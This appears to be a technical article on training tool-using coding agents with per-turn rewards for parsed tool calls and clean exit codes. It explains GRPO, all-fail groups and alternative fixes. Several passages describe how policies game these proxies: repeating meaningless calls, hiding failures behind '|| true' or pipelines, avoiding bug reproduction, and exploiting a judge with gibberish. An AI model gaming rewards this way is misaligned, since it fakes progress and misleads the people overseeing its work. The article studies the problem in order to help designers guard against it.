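# Rewarding tool-using AI agents for each turn: parsed tool calls, clean exit codes, and how policies game them

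## How tool-using agents are trained and what a per-turn reward adds

A tool-using AI agent is a language model that acts by writing commands or function calls. A program executes each one and returns the result as text, which the model reads before writing the next. These agents repair code, look things up in databases and handle customer requests, often over dozens of steps. One standard way to train them is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make the behaviour that earned higher scores more likely.

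In the simplest setup, the agent receives a single score at the end, 1 if it solved the task and 0 otherwise. This provides little feedback on a long task, so designers often add small rewards for things a program can check at each step, such as whether a tool call had valid syntax or a command finished without an error. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes penalties for tool calls with missing or incorrect parameters and for calls that the model puts in its reasoning text, where they don't belong. These penalties have much less weight than the score for passing the task's tests.

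### One episode, turn by turn

An agent might have up to 30 turns to repair a failing program inside a Linux container, an isolated system that a trainer can create and discard at will. A *turn* is one cycle in which the agent writes an action, usually a tool call, and the environment returns the result. An *episode*, also called a rollout or trajectory in papers, is one attempt at the task, from the prompt to the final check.

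The episode opens with a prompt that gives some general instructions and says that a script for totalling monthly sales crashes on certain input files. In turn 1 the agent writes some brief reasoning and a shell command that runs the script. The harness, the software between the model and the container, parses this text, extracts the command and executes it. The script crashes, and the agent receives an error trace and an exit status of 1. Every shell command returns an exit status, and by convention 0 means success. In turn 2 the agent prints the source file (exit status 0). In turn 3 it edits a line (0), and in turn 4 it runs the script again and gets a different crash (1). In turns 5 to 7 it searches the code (0), makes a second edit (0) and runs the script a third time (0). In turn 8 the agent signals that it has finished.

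The *verifier* runs only at this point. This program executes tests that the agent has never seen and sets the *outcome reward*, which is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. If the agent had used up its 30 turns without finishing, the verifier would have tested whatever state the container was in.

In *Endless Terminals*, Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) automatically generated 3,255 terminal tasks and trained three small models on them, with a limit of 16 turns. After each command, the harness reported whether it had succeeded and then returned the output. The only reward came at the end, and it was 1 if the held-out tests passed and 0 otherwise. They also confirmed that the tests fail in the untouched container, so an agent that does nothing gets no reward. This training raised one model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 10.7% to 53.3% on held-out tasks of the same kind, but only from 2.2% to 3.4% on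 TerminalBench 2.0, a harder, human-written benchmark. Training can therefore work without a per-turn bonus, at least on tasks within the model's reach.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, give a compact notation for this. Before turn $t$ the agent has the history $s_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$, where $x$ is the prompt, each $a$ is an action and each $o$ is the resulting observation. The *policy* $\pi$ assigns a probability to each possible next action, given that history. Here the policy is the language model, and training changes the model's weights to shift those probabilities. The verifier assigns one number, $R \in \{0, 1\}$, to the whole episode.

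### How the score changes the policy

Policy-gradient methods, which most agent trainers use, adjust those probabilities directly. The trainer lets the current policy attempt a task several times. For each action the policy took, the algorithm computes the small change to the weights that would make that action more probable in the same situation. It multiplies this change by the *advantage*, a number that measures how much better the episode or turn did than those it is compared with, and applies the result. A positive advantage makes the action more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable.

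This training doesn't analyze why an episode scored well. If a successful repair included a pointless directory listing, the listing gains probability along with the edit that fixed the bug. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy described the method as "sucking supervision through a straw" and complained that it also reinforces every wrong turn on the way to a right answer.

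The usual defence is that, over thousands of episodes, an action that helps turns up more often in high-scoring attempts. The pointless listing turns up about equally in good and bad attempts, so the updates that make it more likely and less likely roughly cancel. This is a fair defence, but if the score also rewards something other than the goal, the same averaging will favour whatever earns that reward just as reliably.

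What remains is to say where the comparison set comes from. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect from each point onwards, and that network is typically about as large as the policy. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped the second network and compared attempts with one another instead. Their method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a *group* of episodes for the same task and gives episode $i$ the advantage

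$$A_i = \frac{G_i - \text{mean}(G_1, \dots, G_N)}{\text{std}(G_1, \dots, G_N) + \epsilon}$$

Here $G_i$ is the return of episode $i$, meaning its total reward, and $N$ is the number of episodes in the group. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The formula in *DeepSeekMath* omits it, but recent versions, such as the one in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), include it. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each mathematics question, but groups of 4 or 16 are more common for long agent episodes, which take a lot of compute.

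Suppose the trainer samples four episodes of the repair task, and one passes the hidden tests. The returns are 1, 0, 0, 0.

- The mean is 0.25, so the winner stands 0.75 above it and each loser 0.25 below.
- The variance is (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.433.
- The winner's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73. Each loser's is −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

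These figures use the standard deviation as *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) defines it, dividing by the group size. Dividing by one less than the group size gives +1.5 and −0.5 instead, which changes the strength of the update but not its direction.

Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), who trained terminal agents much like the one in the example, explain in *ECHO* that the algorithm applies that single advantage equally to every token of the agent's actions in a multi-turn episode. The terminal's replies stay in the context, but the algorithm doesn't apply the advantage to them. If the eight-turn episode above is the winner, its first edit, which left the script still crashing, gets the same +1.73 as the edit that completed the repair. A correct diagnosis in one of the losing episodes gets −0.58.

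If all four episodes fail, every return is 0, so the mean and every numerator are also 0, and dividing by $0 + \epsilon$ still gives 0. The policy then learns nothing from up to 120 turns of computation, although a separate term that holds it near its starting point may still update it. This is an *all-fail group*, and it can be common on hard tasks. The outcome reward gives the same score to an episode that came within a line of the solution and one that spent its 30 turns repeating a misspelt command.

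### Adding a term for each turn

A *shaping term* is any reward that a designer adds to the outcome reward in order to guide learning. If it is positive it is a bonus, and if it is negative, a penalty. With one such term $b_t$ for each turn, the return of an episode of $T$ turns becomes

$$G = R + \sum_{t=1}^{T} b_t$$

The proposal in the running example is a bonus for every command that exits cleanly, set here at 0.01 for illustration. Five of the seven commands in the eight-turn episode exited with status 0, so its return rises from 1 to 1.05. The larger change is in the all-fail group, where the four episodes previously had equal returns. If they contain 24, 18, 12 and 6 clean exits, their returns are now 0.24, 0.18, 0.12 and 0.06, with a mean of 0.15. The first two are above the mean, so they have positive advantages and every action in them becomes more probable, even though all four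 episodes failed the hidden tests.

*SpeechGym* (2026), a training environment for voice agents that handle airline, retail, telecom and banking requests, adds per-turn rewards for this purpose. Each successful tool call adds 0.1 to the reward, each failed call subtracts 0.1, and the task's own success check is still rewarded at the last step. In the paper's illustration, four failed episodes that would each have returned 0 instead return 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10, so the update favours episodes with more successful tool calls. This ranking is useful only to the extent that successful calls go together with progress on the task. The per-turn rewards also change the training objective, and *SpeechGym* states explicitly that only the final success check stays the same.

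A per-turn reward can also attach credit to a particular turn, which a single reward at the end cannot. If the trainer adds all the bonuses into one return per episode, as in the formula above, a clean exit in turn 2 raises the advantage of turn 20 as much as its own. *SpeechGym* instead gives each turn the sum of the rewards from that turn onwards, with a discount of 0.99 for each step into the future, so a turn gets no credit for what happened before it. *CodeDance* (2025), which trains a model to reason about images by writing code, similarly gives a penalty of −0.5 to each turn whose code fails to execute. The discounted sum of these penalties yields an advantage for each turn, separate from the reward for the whole episode, so a bad call can become less likely even if the episode ended with the right answer.

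### Why parsed calls and clean exits appeal

A per-turn reward must be based on a *per-turn signal*, a fact about a single turn that a program can check without judgement. One readily available signal is a *parsed tool call*, a call whose text fits the required syntax, so that the system can execute it. Another is a *clean exit*, a command that ends with exit status 0.

Checking whether a tool call parsed and whether its exit code was clean takes almost no extra computation, because the harness must parse the call before running it and the exit status arrives with the output. Both checks are deterministic functions of the record, so anyone can recompute the reward from the logs and get the same figure. Both are also available at every turn in which the agent acts, unlike most things a designer might want to measure. *ANTE* (2026), which trains coding agents to predict the results of their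 own commands, says that the harness in a terminal returns two signals, the exit status of each command and the hidden test's verdict after the episode. A designer who finds the verdict too sparse will naturally consider the exit status next.

The main alternative is a second language model that reads each step and grades it. In principle, this judge can assess whether a step made sense, which an exit status cannot, but it can take work to train and the policy may learn to exploit it. *KAT-Coder-V2.5* reports that an untrained model did not apply the grading rubric strictly, so the team had to train a dedicated judge on episodes that people had annotated. Karpathy told Patel of a worse case, in which a model trained against a judge suddenly reached near-perfect scores on mathematics problems. Its answers began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string to which the judge gave full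 marks. An exit status has no hidden weakness of this sort because the rule that produces it is short and public, which is probably a good part of its appeal.

Simple execution checks have spread beyond terminal tasks. *Tool-R1* (2025) bases its reward on a grade for the final answer, the share of the agent's code blocks that parse, and the share that run without errors. *SEARL* (2026) rewards the agent at each step for a plan that parses into executable subtasks, a tool call that executes and returns valid output, and output in the right format.

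The worry is that a clean-exit bonus rewards any command that exits without an error, even if it doesn't help repair the program, which is the designer's goal. The update then makes these unhelpful commands more probable.

*Proxy gaming* is the general name for raising a measured stand-in for a goal without advancing the goal. A policy can do this without intending to, as long as the stand-in can rise by itself and training rewards the rise. Several reward designs account for this from the start. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) gives 0.1 for each turn with a valid tool call but caps the total at 1, because a model may otherwise repeat meaningless calls. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer through both its screen and a set of tools, rewards a call only if it succeeds, does more than read, and has not appeared before with the same arguments.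 *MUA-RL* (2025) lists format rewards and tool-execution rewards as typical of the field but uses neither, partly because a complicated reward may discourage trial and error, and partly so that an agent gets no reward for the syntax of its calls.

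## Deciding whether a per-turn reward is needed

The main argument for a per-turn reward is that the policy learns nothing from an all-fail group, so a designer should first work out how common those groups will be. If each episode solves the task with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all $G$ episodes in a group fail is

$$P(\text{all fail}) = (1 - p)^G$$

If the agent in the running example repairs the program in 2% of its attempts ($p = 0.02$) and the trainer samples 8 episodes per group ($G = 8$), about 85% of groups are all-fail, since 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85. The last column of the table gives the average number of episodes the trainer must run to get one group with a success, which is $G$ divided by $1 - (1-p)^G$.

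| Success rate $p$ | Group size $G$ | All-fail groups | Episodes per group with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8 | 85% | 54 |
| 0.05 | 8 | 66% | 24 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 17% | 10 |
| 0.02 | 32 | 52% | 67 |

With the same reward, an agent that starts at a 20% success rate needs less than a fifth as many episodes for each useful group as one that starts at 2%.

The formula assumes that all tasks are equally hard, but real tasks vary widely in difficulty. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) generated 13,565 terminal tasks and ran Gemini-3-Flash-Preview eight times on each of 250 of them. The model succeeded in 49% of attempts. If every task had that success rate, the all-fail share would be 0.5%, but it was 40%. Variation in difficulty always raises this share, so the formula gives a lower bound when a designer uses an average success rate.

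It is better to measure the all-fail share directly, by running one full group on each of a few hundred tasks with the model that will enter reinforcement learning. This also shows which tasks are responsible. Some of them may be impossible, and on those a clean-exit bonus would keep rewarding the agent for activity that can't lead to a repair.

### What SpeechGym shows

*SpeechGym*, for example, introduced a per-turn reward to solve this problem. A frozen copy of a 30-billion-parameter speech model plays the customer, and a second copy, which is being trained, plays the agent. Each group has four episodes of up to 50 steps. The agent earns the outcome reward only if it meets every condition of the task, such as leaving the database in the right final state, and it gets no partial credit.

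Speech makes these tasks much harder. The untrained agent misheard a name, number or other value in 32% of spoken episodes, against 2% when the same conversations were in text. A misheard order number causes a failed call, and the agent often repeats that call until it runs out of steps. With the outcome reward alone, only 16% of groups contained any difference in returns, and the trainer generated the other 84% only to discard them. Adding the bonus and penalty for tool calls raised the share of groups with a difference to 99.6%.

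The researchers then tested the trained agent on τ-Voice, a separately built benchmark with different simulated callers and voices, telephone-quality sound and its own scoring code. Success rose from 24% before training to 53% after it overall, from 24% to 62% on airline tasks, from 45% to 73% on retail and from 4% to 24% on telecom. τ-Voice draws on the same set of task scenarios as the training environment, so the result shows that the skill carries over to a different test setup, but is weaker evidence that it carries over to new tasks.

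The agent shows little sign of having learned to pad its episodes with easy calls. Its average number of turns fell from 26 to 24, but a tool call in *SpeechGym* doesn't use up a conversational turn, so the fall in tokens per task, from 51,195 to 48,398, is probably better evidence. The agent also made unauthorised database changes in 10% of tasks, down from 23%, and got stuck in repeated calls in 5%, down from 14%.

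These results don't show how much the bonus contributed. The 24% is the model's score before any reinforcement learning, and the paper gives no final score for an agent trained on outcomes alone. According to the paper, outcome-only training still works but wastes about four fifths of the episodes. An outcome-only run would need roughly six times as many groups to collect the same number of useful ones, and it might then have done as well, better, or much worse.

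The jump from 16% to 99.6% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it only measures whether the returns in a group differ. Adding a random number to each return would make them differ in every group. The higher-scoring failures also need to be closer to success (what drives the update in an all-fail group has to be checked separately). There is good reason to think they often were in *SpeechGym*, because a call with a misheard argument fails against the database and a correct one succeeds. But the bonuses could still add up to more than the reward for completing the task.

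Small group size is another possible explanation for the shortage of signal. If every discarded group contained only failures and the tasks were equally hard, discarding 84% of groups of four would imply a success rate of about 4% per episode. At that rate, only about 25% of groups of 32 would contain nothing but failures. Groups of 32 would require eight times as many episodes per task, and the paper doesn't test them.

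### Agents that learned from outcomes

Several terminal agents have improved without any per-turn reward. Shrivastava and colleagues ran ordinary GRPO with only the outcome reward as the baseline for their own method. During this training, the smaller model often solved the task in fewer than 15% of its episodes. Ivison and colleagues describe their recipe as outcome-only. Some of their verifiers apply a numerical threshold, such as 95% accuracy, and they mention continuous rewards for some tasks, but all of these depend on the result, not on whether a particular command ran cleanly.

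| Training run | Starting model | Group size | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrivastava and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 16 | Held-out tasks like the training set | 34.2% | 54.9% |
| Shrivastava and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 16 | TerminalBench 2.0 | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| Ivison and colleagues | Qwen 3.5 2B | 32 | TerminalBench Lite | 7.1% | 18.2% |
| Ivison and colleagues | Qwen 3.5 9B | 32 | TerminalBench Lite | 49.4% | 65.6% |
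| Ivison and colleagues | Qwen 3.5 9B | 32 | TerminalBench 2.1 | 20.5% | 29.6% |

The 2-billion-parameter model is the most useful case for this decision. It started at 7.1% on the easier benchmark and improved from 1.9% to 5.3% on the harder one, so a weak starting model doesn't by itself make a per-turn bonus necessary. But its training set covered a wide range of difficulty, and its groups were eight times the size of those in *SpeechGym*.

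These runs don't prove a bonus would have been useless either, because neither team trained a version with one. But they do shift the burden of proof to the designer who wants to reward clean exits. That designer should be able to explain why the ordinary recipe fails on their task set, and should have tried the simpler fixes.

### Raising the success rate first

The turn limit is the easiest thing to check. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-8B on SWE-Gym, a collection of real software repairs, and scored it by the share of tests that passed. With a limit of 10 tool calls, training left the score at 3%. With 25 calls, the score rose from 4% to 18%, and with 40 calls, from 4% to 22%. These figures are rough, because the runs with more calls also allowed longer responses and the evaluation used only 25 tasks.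 Still, a per-turn bonus under the 10-call limit would have rewarded tidy commands in episodes that had almost no chance of completing the repair.

The tasks may also be at fault. Ivison and colleagues had a stronger model review their first 14,601 tasks, and it judged that 76.4% had tests too weak to enforce the instructions. In about 4%, the instructions contradicted either the tests or the environment, which can make a task unsolvable for any agent. Repairing or dropping the faulty tasks raised the trained 9B model's score on TerminalBench Lite from 59.8% to 65.6%. That is a larger gain than many changes to the reward can be expected to produce, and fixing the tasks also improves the outcome reward itself.

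The usual next step is a *supervised warm start*, which trains the model to imitate example episodes, typically from a stronger model, before reinforcement learning. Shrivastava and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with a version first trained on about 15,000 such episodes. After the same outcome-only reinforcement learning, the warm-started version solved 63.5% of held-out tasks and 7.6% of TerminalBench 2.0, while the other solved 54.9% and 2.7%. The warm-started version had already reached 5.6% on TerminalBench 2.0 before reinforcement learning.

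A warm start requires examples and can make a good model worse. In tests by Ivison and colleagues, training on a large mix of examples raised Qwen 3 8B's score on TerminalBench Lite from 7.3% to 16.4% but lowered the newer Qwen 3.5 9B's from 41.9% to 31.3%. They suspect that the teacher models that produced the older examples were too weak for the newer model, so they trained Qwen 3.5 with reinforcement learning without a warm start.

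A warm start can also recreate the problem it was meant to solve. In *RC-GRPO*, Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026) observed that a model trained on ideal examples may produce nearly identical episodes. If they all fail or all succeed, GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from. They therefore included failed episodes in the warm start, labeled each episode as high or low quality, and then asked for a mixture of the two within each group. They kept the reward at 1 for success and 0 for failure.

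On a benchmark of multi-turn function calls, Qwen2.5-7B scored 48.75% with the ordinary warm start and GRPO. It scored 73.75% when Zhong and colleagues changed only the warm start, and 85% when they also mixed the labels during reinforcement learning. LLaMA-3.1-8B went from 35% to 46.25% and then 48.75%. The category scores imply a test set of 80 tasks, so LLaMA's second improvement amounts to two tasks. Most of the benefit seems to come from the more varied warm-start examples, which require no change to the training algorithm beyond the labels in the prompt.

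Easier tasks raise $p$ without any examples, but they help only if skill on them carries over to the hard ones. Wang and Ammanabrolu tested this in TextWorld, a text adventure game, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training on games with 2 rooms and 3 objects raised success on games with 8 rooms and 12 objects from 3% to 27%. Training on games with 8 rooms and 3 objects raised it to 51%, the same as training on the hard games directly. The transfer was much smaller on SWE-Gym, where training on the tasks with the shortest test suites added 4.8 percentage points on medium tasks and 3.6 on hard ones.

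Instead of adding easy tasks, one can filter out hopeless ones. Shrivastava and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-5 had solved at least once in 16 attempts. This removes most impossible tasks, but not those that are only too hard for an 8B model. Filtering on the policy's own attempts is stricter but requires running them.

Either approach can go too far. When Ivison and colleagues trained their 9B model on the tasks from *Endless Terminals*, every episode succeeded in more and more groups as the model improved. Such a group also gives no update, because its returns are identical. By the end, the trainer was generating seven times the minimum number of episodes needed to fill a batch. A task set that suits the agent early in training may become too easy as it improves.

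### Getting more signal from the same tasks

Larger groups help on any particular hard task. At a success rate of $p$, half the groups contain a success when the group size is about $0.7/p$, or 35 episodes at a 2% success rate. But larger groups don't make successes more frequent. At that rate, 256 episodes yield about five successes on average, whether they are split into 32 groups of 8 or 8 groups of 32. The smaller groups give slightly more groups with a signal, 4.8 on average against 3.8.

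Larger groups may instead help by making training more stable. Ivison and colleagues compared these same two arrangements in early experiments and found that the larger groups limited the reward collapse they saw with groups of 8. Larger groups are harder to use when episodes are long, because 32 attempts of 30 turns each come to 960 turns for a single task.

Another option is to discard groups with identical returns and sample new tasks until the batch is full. This keeps the number of useful groups from varying widely between updates, but it adds no information by itself, because the discarded groups would have contributed no reward-driven update. In the training run by Ivison and colleagues, about 40% of groups contained only failures even with 32 episodes each, and the model still improved.

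If the trainer discards all-fail groups, it generates about 1.7 groups for each one it keeps when 40% are all-fail, 2 at 50%, and nearly 7 at 85%. Discarding also leaves the hardest tasks out of training for as long as the agent can't solve them, which is reasonable only if easier tasks teach the missing skills.

*Partial credit* changes the outcome reward but is still based on the final result. Suppose the program has ten hidden tests, and four failed repairs leave it passing 3, 3, 5 and 8 of them. A reward for the share of tests passed can rank these episodes, while the all-or-nothing reward gives each of them 0. The fourth agent probably understood more of the problem than the first, but a count of clean exits might rank either one higher.

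If the reward is the fraction of tests passed, and 3 of the 10 passed before the agent did anything, it would earn 0.3 for finishing at once. A better design gives credit only for tests that failed at the start, and withholds it if the agent breaks one that used to pass. The agent may also pass the easy tests and never attempt the difficult one, so the complete repair should earn clearly more than the sum of the parts. Weak tests also do more harm, since each is now a separate way to earn reward. Where the checker already has several components, as in *SpeechGym*, the designer could average them instead of multiplying them. This would be a natural comparison for the tool-call bonus, but the paper doesn't include it.

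A model can also learn from failed episodes without being rewarded for anything in them. Shrivastava and colleagues added a second training objective, predicting the terminal's output from the model's own commands. The model can then learn from a failed command by predicting its error message, with no bonus or penalty for the failure. With this objective, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 54.9% to 63.7% on held-out tasks and from 2.7% to 5.2% on TerminalBench 2.0.

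The method needs no extra episodes, but its weight needs tuning. A weight of 0.05 worked well, while at 0.2 some runs collapsed into episodes whose output was easy to predict but no longer useful, which is close to proxy gaming. One advantage is that the method has been compared directly with outcome-only training. The terminal feedback is also what a designer would use to build a clean-exit bonus.

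### Removing errors from winning episodes

Some designers want a per-turn reward even though their agents succeed often enough. The successful episodes are full of failed commands, and the outcome reward reinforces those along with the rest. *CLEANER* (Xu, Chen and Li, 2026) addresses this by editing the episodes before training. It rejects rewards for individual tool executions because earlier work had found that agents optimize these at the expense of the final result.

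Their agents answer mathematics, science and coding questions with the help of a Python interpreter. When code crashes, the model sees the error and gets up to three chances to correct it. If a correction runs, the system replaces the failed code with it, as if the agent had written it the first time. The system also replaces the original reasoning unless the old and new code are similar. It then recomputes the probability of the corrected code given the cleaned history, because the model wrote that code after seeing an error that has been removed.

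With a 4-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 59.4% to 67.1%. Much of that gain depends on the learning rate. At half the rate, ordinary outcome-only training reached 63.3% and the cleaned version 64.2%, only 0.9 points higher. On the 2024 competition, the gain was 6.0 points at the original rate and 3.9 at half the rate. So the method probably helps, but by less than the headline comparison suggests.

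Cleaning would also be harder to apply to the running example. A shell command can change files before it fails, so the trainer would have to restore the container before running the corrected command. Otherwise, the cleaned record wouldn't match what happened in the container. An agent that repairs software also needs practice at recovering from errors, and cleaning could reduce that practice. Xu and colleagues recognized this risk with their 7B model and left 30% of its episodes unedited. Above all, cleaning can't rank the members of an all-fail group. It may raise the success rate by getting the agent past a crash, but if every answer is still wrong, the returns are still equal.

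### A rule for the designer

These considerations suggest an order of work for the agent that repairs programs.

1. Choose the starting model, with a warm start if it helps, and run one full group on each of a few hundred training tasks. Record the all-fail share as well as the average success rate.
2. Inspect the tasks that never succeed. Repair faulty tests, drop impossible tasks, and check whether the agent is running out of turns.
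3. Add easier tasks, enlarge the groups as far as the budget allows, and discard groups with identical returns. Consider partial credit if the hidden tests measure real progress. Then measure the all-fail share again.
4. Add a per-turn reward only if most groups still carry no signal.

What counts as "most" depends on how much extra computation the designer will accept. If fewer than 50% of groups are all-fail, discarding them at most doubles the number of episodes needed, and running those extra episodes is usually safer than changing what the agent is trained to do. At 85%, training needs almost seven times as many episodes, and a bonus that actually tracks progress could save a great deal of computation. If the agent never succeeds at any task in the set, running more episodes won't help, and the designer needs better examples, easier tasks or some form of intermediate reward.

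A designer who reaches the fourth step should also run outcome-only training, with the same starting model and number of episodes as the shaped run, and compare the two on hidden tests. Wang and Ammanabrolu found that per-turn rewards sped up training but that performance and stability depended heavily on the algorithm, so this comparison is needed even if another team got good results with its own setup.

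## Choosing a signal: what parsed tool calls and exit codes measure

If every episode in most groups still fails after the simpler fixes, the designer needs a signal that ranks failed episodes by how close they came to a repair. Parsed tool calls and clean exits measure only whether the agent's calls were well formed and whether its commands finished without reporting an error.

### Four levels of a valid tool call

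A "valid" call may mean different things in different papers. Suppose the agent in the running example has an `edit_file` tool that takes a path, the text to replace and the new text. The harness can check a call to this tool at four levels, and a call that fails at one level doesn't reach the next.

| Level | What the harness checks | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text parses | The output contains a call in the expected place and format | The tool may not exist |
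| Tool exists | The name is on the list of available tools | An argument may be missing or of the wrong type |
| Arguments fit the schema | Every required argument is present and has the right type | The file may not exist, or may not contain the text to replace |
| Call executes | The tool runs and returns no error | The edit may be useless or harmful |

Even a call that passes the fourth level can be the wrong call. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, describe an airline agent whose simulated customer flatters it while asking to cancel two reservations and change a third. Before training, the agent talked for 56 turns, tried to cancel the wrong reservation and searched for flights between the wrong cities. A reward for successful calls would be the same for that search as for one between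 the right cities, because both execute.

The tool-call penalties in the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* cover several of these levels. The penalty for a call inside the reasoning text belongs to the first level, because the harness can't reliably parse a call there. The penalty for missing or incorrect parameters depends on an error marker that the harness adds to the tool's reply. One of the report's examples is an edit that tried to replace text that wasn't in the file. That call had a real tool name and well-formed arguments, and it failed only at the fourth level, probably because the agent had a wrong or outdated idea of what the file contained. The same penalty therefore covers both bad syntax and mistaken beliefs about the code.

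Kuaishou's team applies the penalties whether or not an episode succeeds, along with others for repeating a tool within one turn or making too many parallel calls. It ranks failed episodes using two separate rewards rather than relying on these checks. One is for the share of unit tests that pass, and the other is for finding the relevant files, measured by an F2 score, which combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight. Both are closer to progress on the repair than call syntax is, although the second requires a list of the files that matter.

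Parse rates also measure little once a model is competent. If 99% of an agent's calls parse, about 74% of its 30-turn episodes contain no parsing failure (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74), and the differences among the rest are mostly luck. A high parse rate in one harness also may not carry over to another. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* warns that a model trained in a single harness can become tied to its call format, and that parsing failures then rise significantly when the format changes. The team therefore varied the format during training, using structured function calls, code blocks and tags.

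When the tool is a shell, the first three levels check almost nothing, because the schema usually requires only a command and accepts any string. A call to run `pyhton sales.py` parses, names a real tool and has an argument of the right type. The error shows up only in the exit status, after the shell fails to find a program called `pyhton`.

### What an exit status means

An exit status is a whole number from 0 to 255. Zero means success, and the other values can report different kinds of failure, according to *3.7.5 Exit Status*, a page of GNU's Bash manual. Bash returns 127 if it can't find a command, 126 if it finds the command but can't execute it, and 128 + N if signal N killed the command. A misspelt command such as `pyhton` returns 127, which few designers would want to reward.

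The meaning of an exit code below 126 depends on the program. *Command exit status*, a set of course notes, says that commands share no standard set of failure codes. GNU's *Exit status* lists 14 basic utilities that use other codes or give 0 and 1 other meanings, including `ls`, `sort`, `test` and `timeout`. Several of the commands that matter most in debugging return 1 as a normal result.

- `grep`, which searches text, returns 0 if it selects a line, 1 if it selects none and 2 if an error occurred, according to the GNU manual. With the `-q` option it returns 0 after selecting a line even if there was also an error.
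- `diff`, which compares files, returns 0 if they are the same, 1 if they differ and 2 if there was trouble, as GNU's *13 Invoking diff* sets out.
- `pytest`, which runs Python tests, has seven codes. In pytest's *Exit codes*, 0 means that all tests passed and 1 that the tests ran and some failed. A usage error gives 4, and a run that finds no tests gives 5.

A turn can also contain several commands, but the harness normally records only one exit status for the whole turn. Under POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, a series of commands separated by semicolons returns the status of the last one. A pipeline, which feeds the output of one command into the next, also returns the last command's status by default. So `pytest test_sales.py | tail -5`, which shows only the end of a long test report, returns 0 even if every test fails, because `tail` succeeds. A command sent to the background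 with `&` returns 0 immediately, whatever happens to it later.

The operator `||` runs a second command only if the first one fails, and the whole line then takes the second command's status. The second command can be `true`, which GNU's manual page *TRUE(1)* (2024) describes as "do nothing, successfully". The documentation for another version of the tool, uutils' *true*, gives adding `|| true` after a command as the way to make any command exit with 0. People have good reasons to do this in scripts, such as keeping a failed optional step from stopping the rest.

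| What the agent runs | Exit status | What it contributes to the repair |
|---|---|---|
| `grep` for a function name, with no match | 1 | Rules out a file |
| `diff` on expected and actual output, which differ | 1 | Shows which total is wrong |
| A test that reproduces the bug | 1 | Confirms the fault and gives a way to check the fix |
| `true` | 0 | Nothing |
| `echo "fixed"` | 0 | Nothing |
| A failing test run piped into `tail` | 0 | Useful output, but the status hides the failure |
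| A crashing script with `true` as its fallback | 0 | Possibly an error trace, but the status hides the crash |

The designer can correct some of this with `pipefail`, an option in Bash and POSIX that makes a pipeline return a non-zero status if any command in it does. The failing test run piped into `tail` would then return 1. But the reward would also penalize some harmless commands. If `head` prints the first line of a very long file and closes the pipe, the system may use signal 13 to kill the command still sending the rest, and the pipeline then returns 141.

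Another correction is a rule for each common command, so that 0 and 1 both count as normal for `grep`, `diff` and `pytest`. This works only when the codes are unambiguous. One of the bad cases in the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* is an attempt to run pytest through Python in an environment where pytest isn't installed. Python also exits with 1 then, so the rule would count a missing program as a failed test.

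Kuaishou's team had the same problem when building its training environments. A script could finish without error even though the intended tests had never run, so the team stopped relying on exit codes to decide whether an environment worked. Its checker instead reads the test framework's structured output and accepts an environment only if it finds more than 90% of the expected tests and gets the same results on repeated runs.

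### Why the bonus discourages reproducing the bug

In the eight-turn episode described at the start, the agent ran the crashing script in turn 1 and again, after its first edit, in turn 4. Both runs exited with status 1 and earned no bonus. If the agent had printed a file in each of those turns instead, its bonuses would have totaled 0.07 rather than 0.05, but it would not have seen the error trace that located the fault.

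The lost 0.02 is small next to an outcome reward of 1, but when every episode in a group fails, there is no outcome reward to outweigh it. Suppose two failed episodes each contain 20 commands. In the first, the agent reproduces the crash, edits the script and retests it, and 6 of its commands exit with 1. In the second, the agent reads 20 files and changes nothing. The first episode's return is 0.14 and the second's is 0.20. If these are the only two episodes in the group, the update makes reading more likely and testing less likely, although the first agent was much closer to a repair.

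A clean-exit bonus may conflict with other parts of the reward. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* gives its judge model a criterion for bug-fixing episodes in which the agent never tries to reproduce the fault, run a test or debug before making changes. An agent that correctly finds the cause by reading the code falls into a separate category. Adding a clean-exit bonus to such a system would reward the agent for avoiding the behaviour that the judge is meant to encourage.

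In turn 7, the script that exited with 1 in turns 1 and 4 exits with 0, which is evidence that the crash has gone. Of the five clean exits in the episode, only this one depends on the repair. A designer could choose one command in advance and reward the agent only when that command's exit status changes from 1 to 0. That would be a better signal, but it still wouldn't show that the monthly totals were correct, and a policy can get a clean exit without a repair.

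Faults in the sandbox, the container where the agent works, cause some non-zero exits. When Kuaishou's team audited a sample of early episodes, about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox. In the worst cases, one fault left the agent with empty observations for about 40 more steps. If each clean exit earned a bonus, an episode's rank in its group would depend partly on whether it hit such a fault. Repairing the sandbox brought the error rate below 2%, and designers should do the same work before rewarding any signal from the sandbox.

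### Testing the signal on recorded episodes

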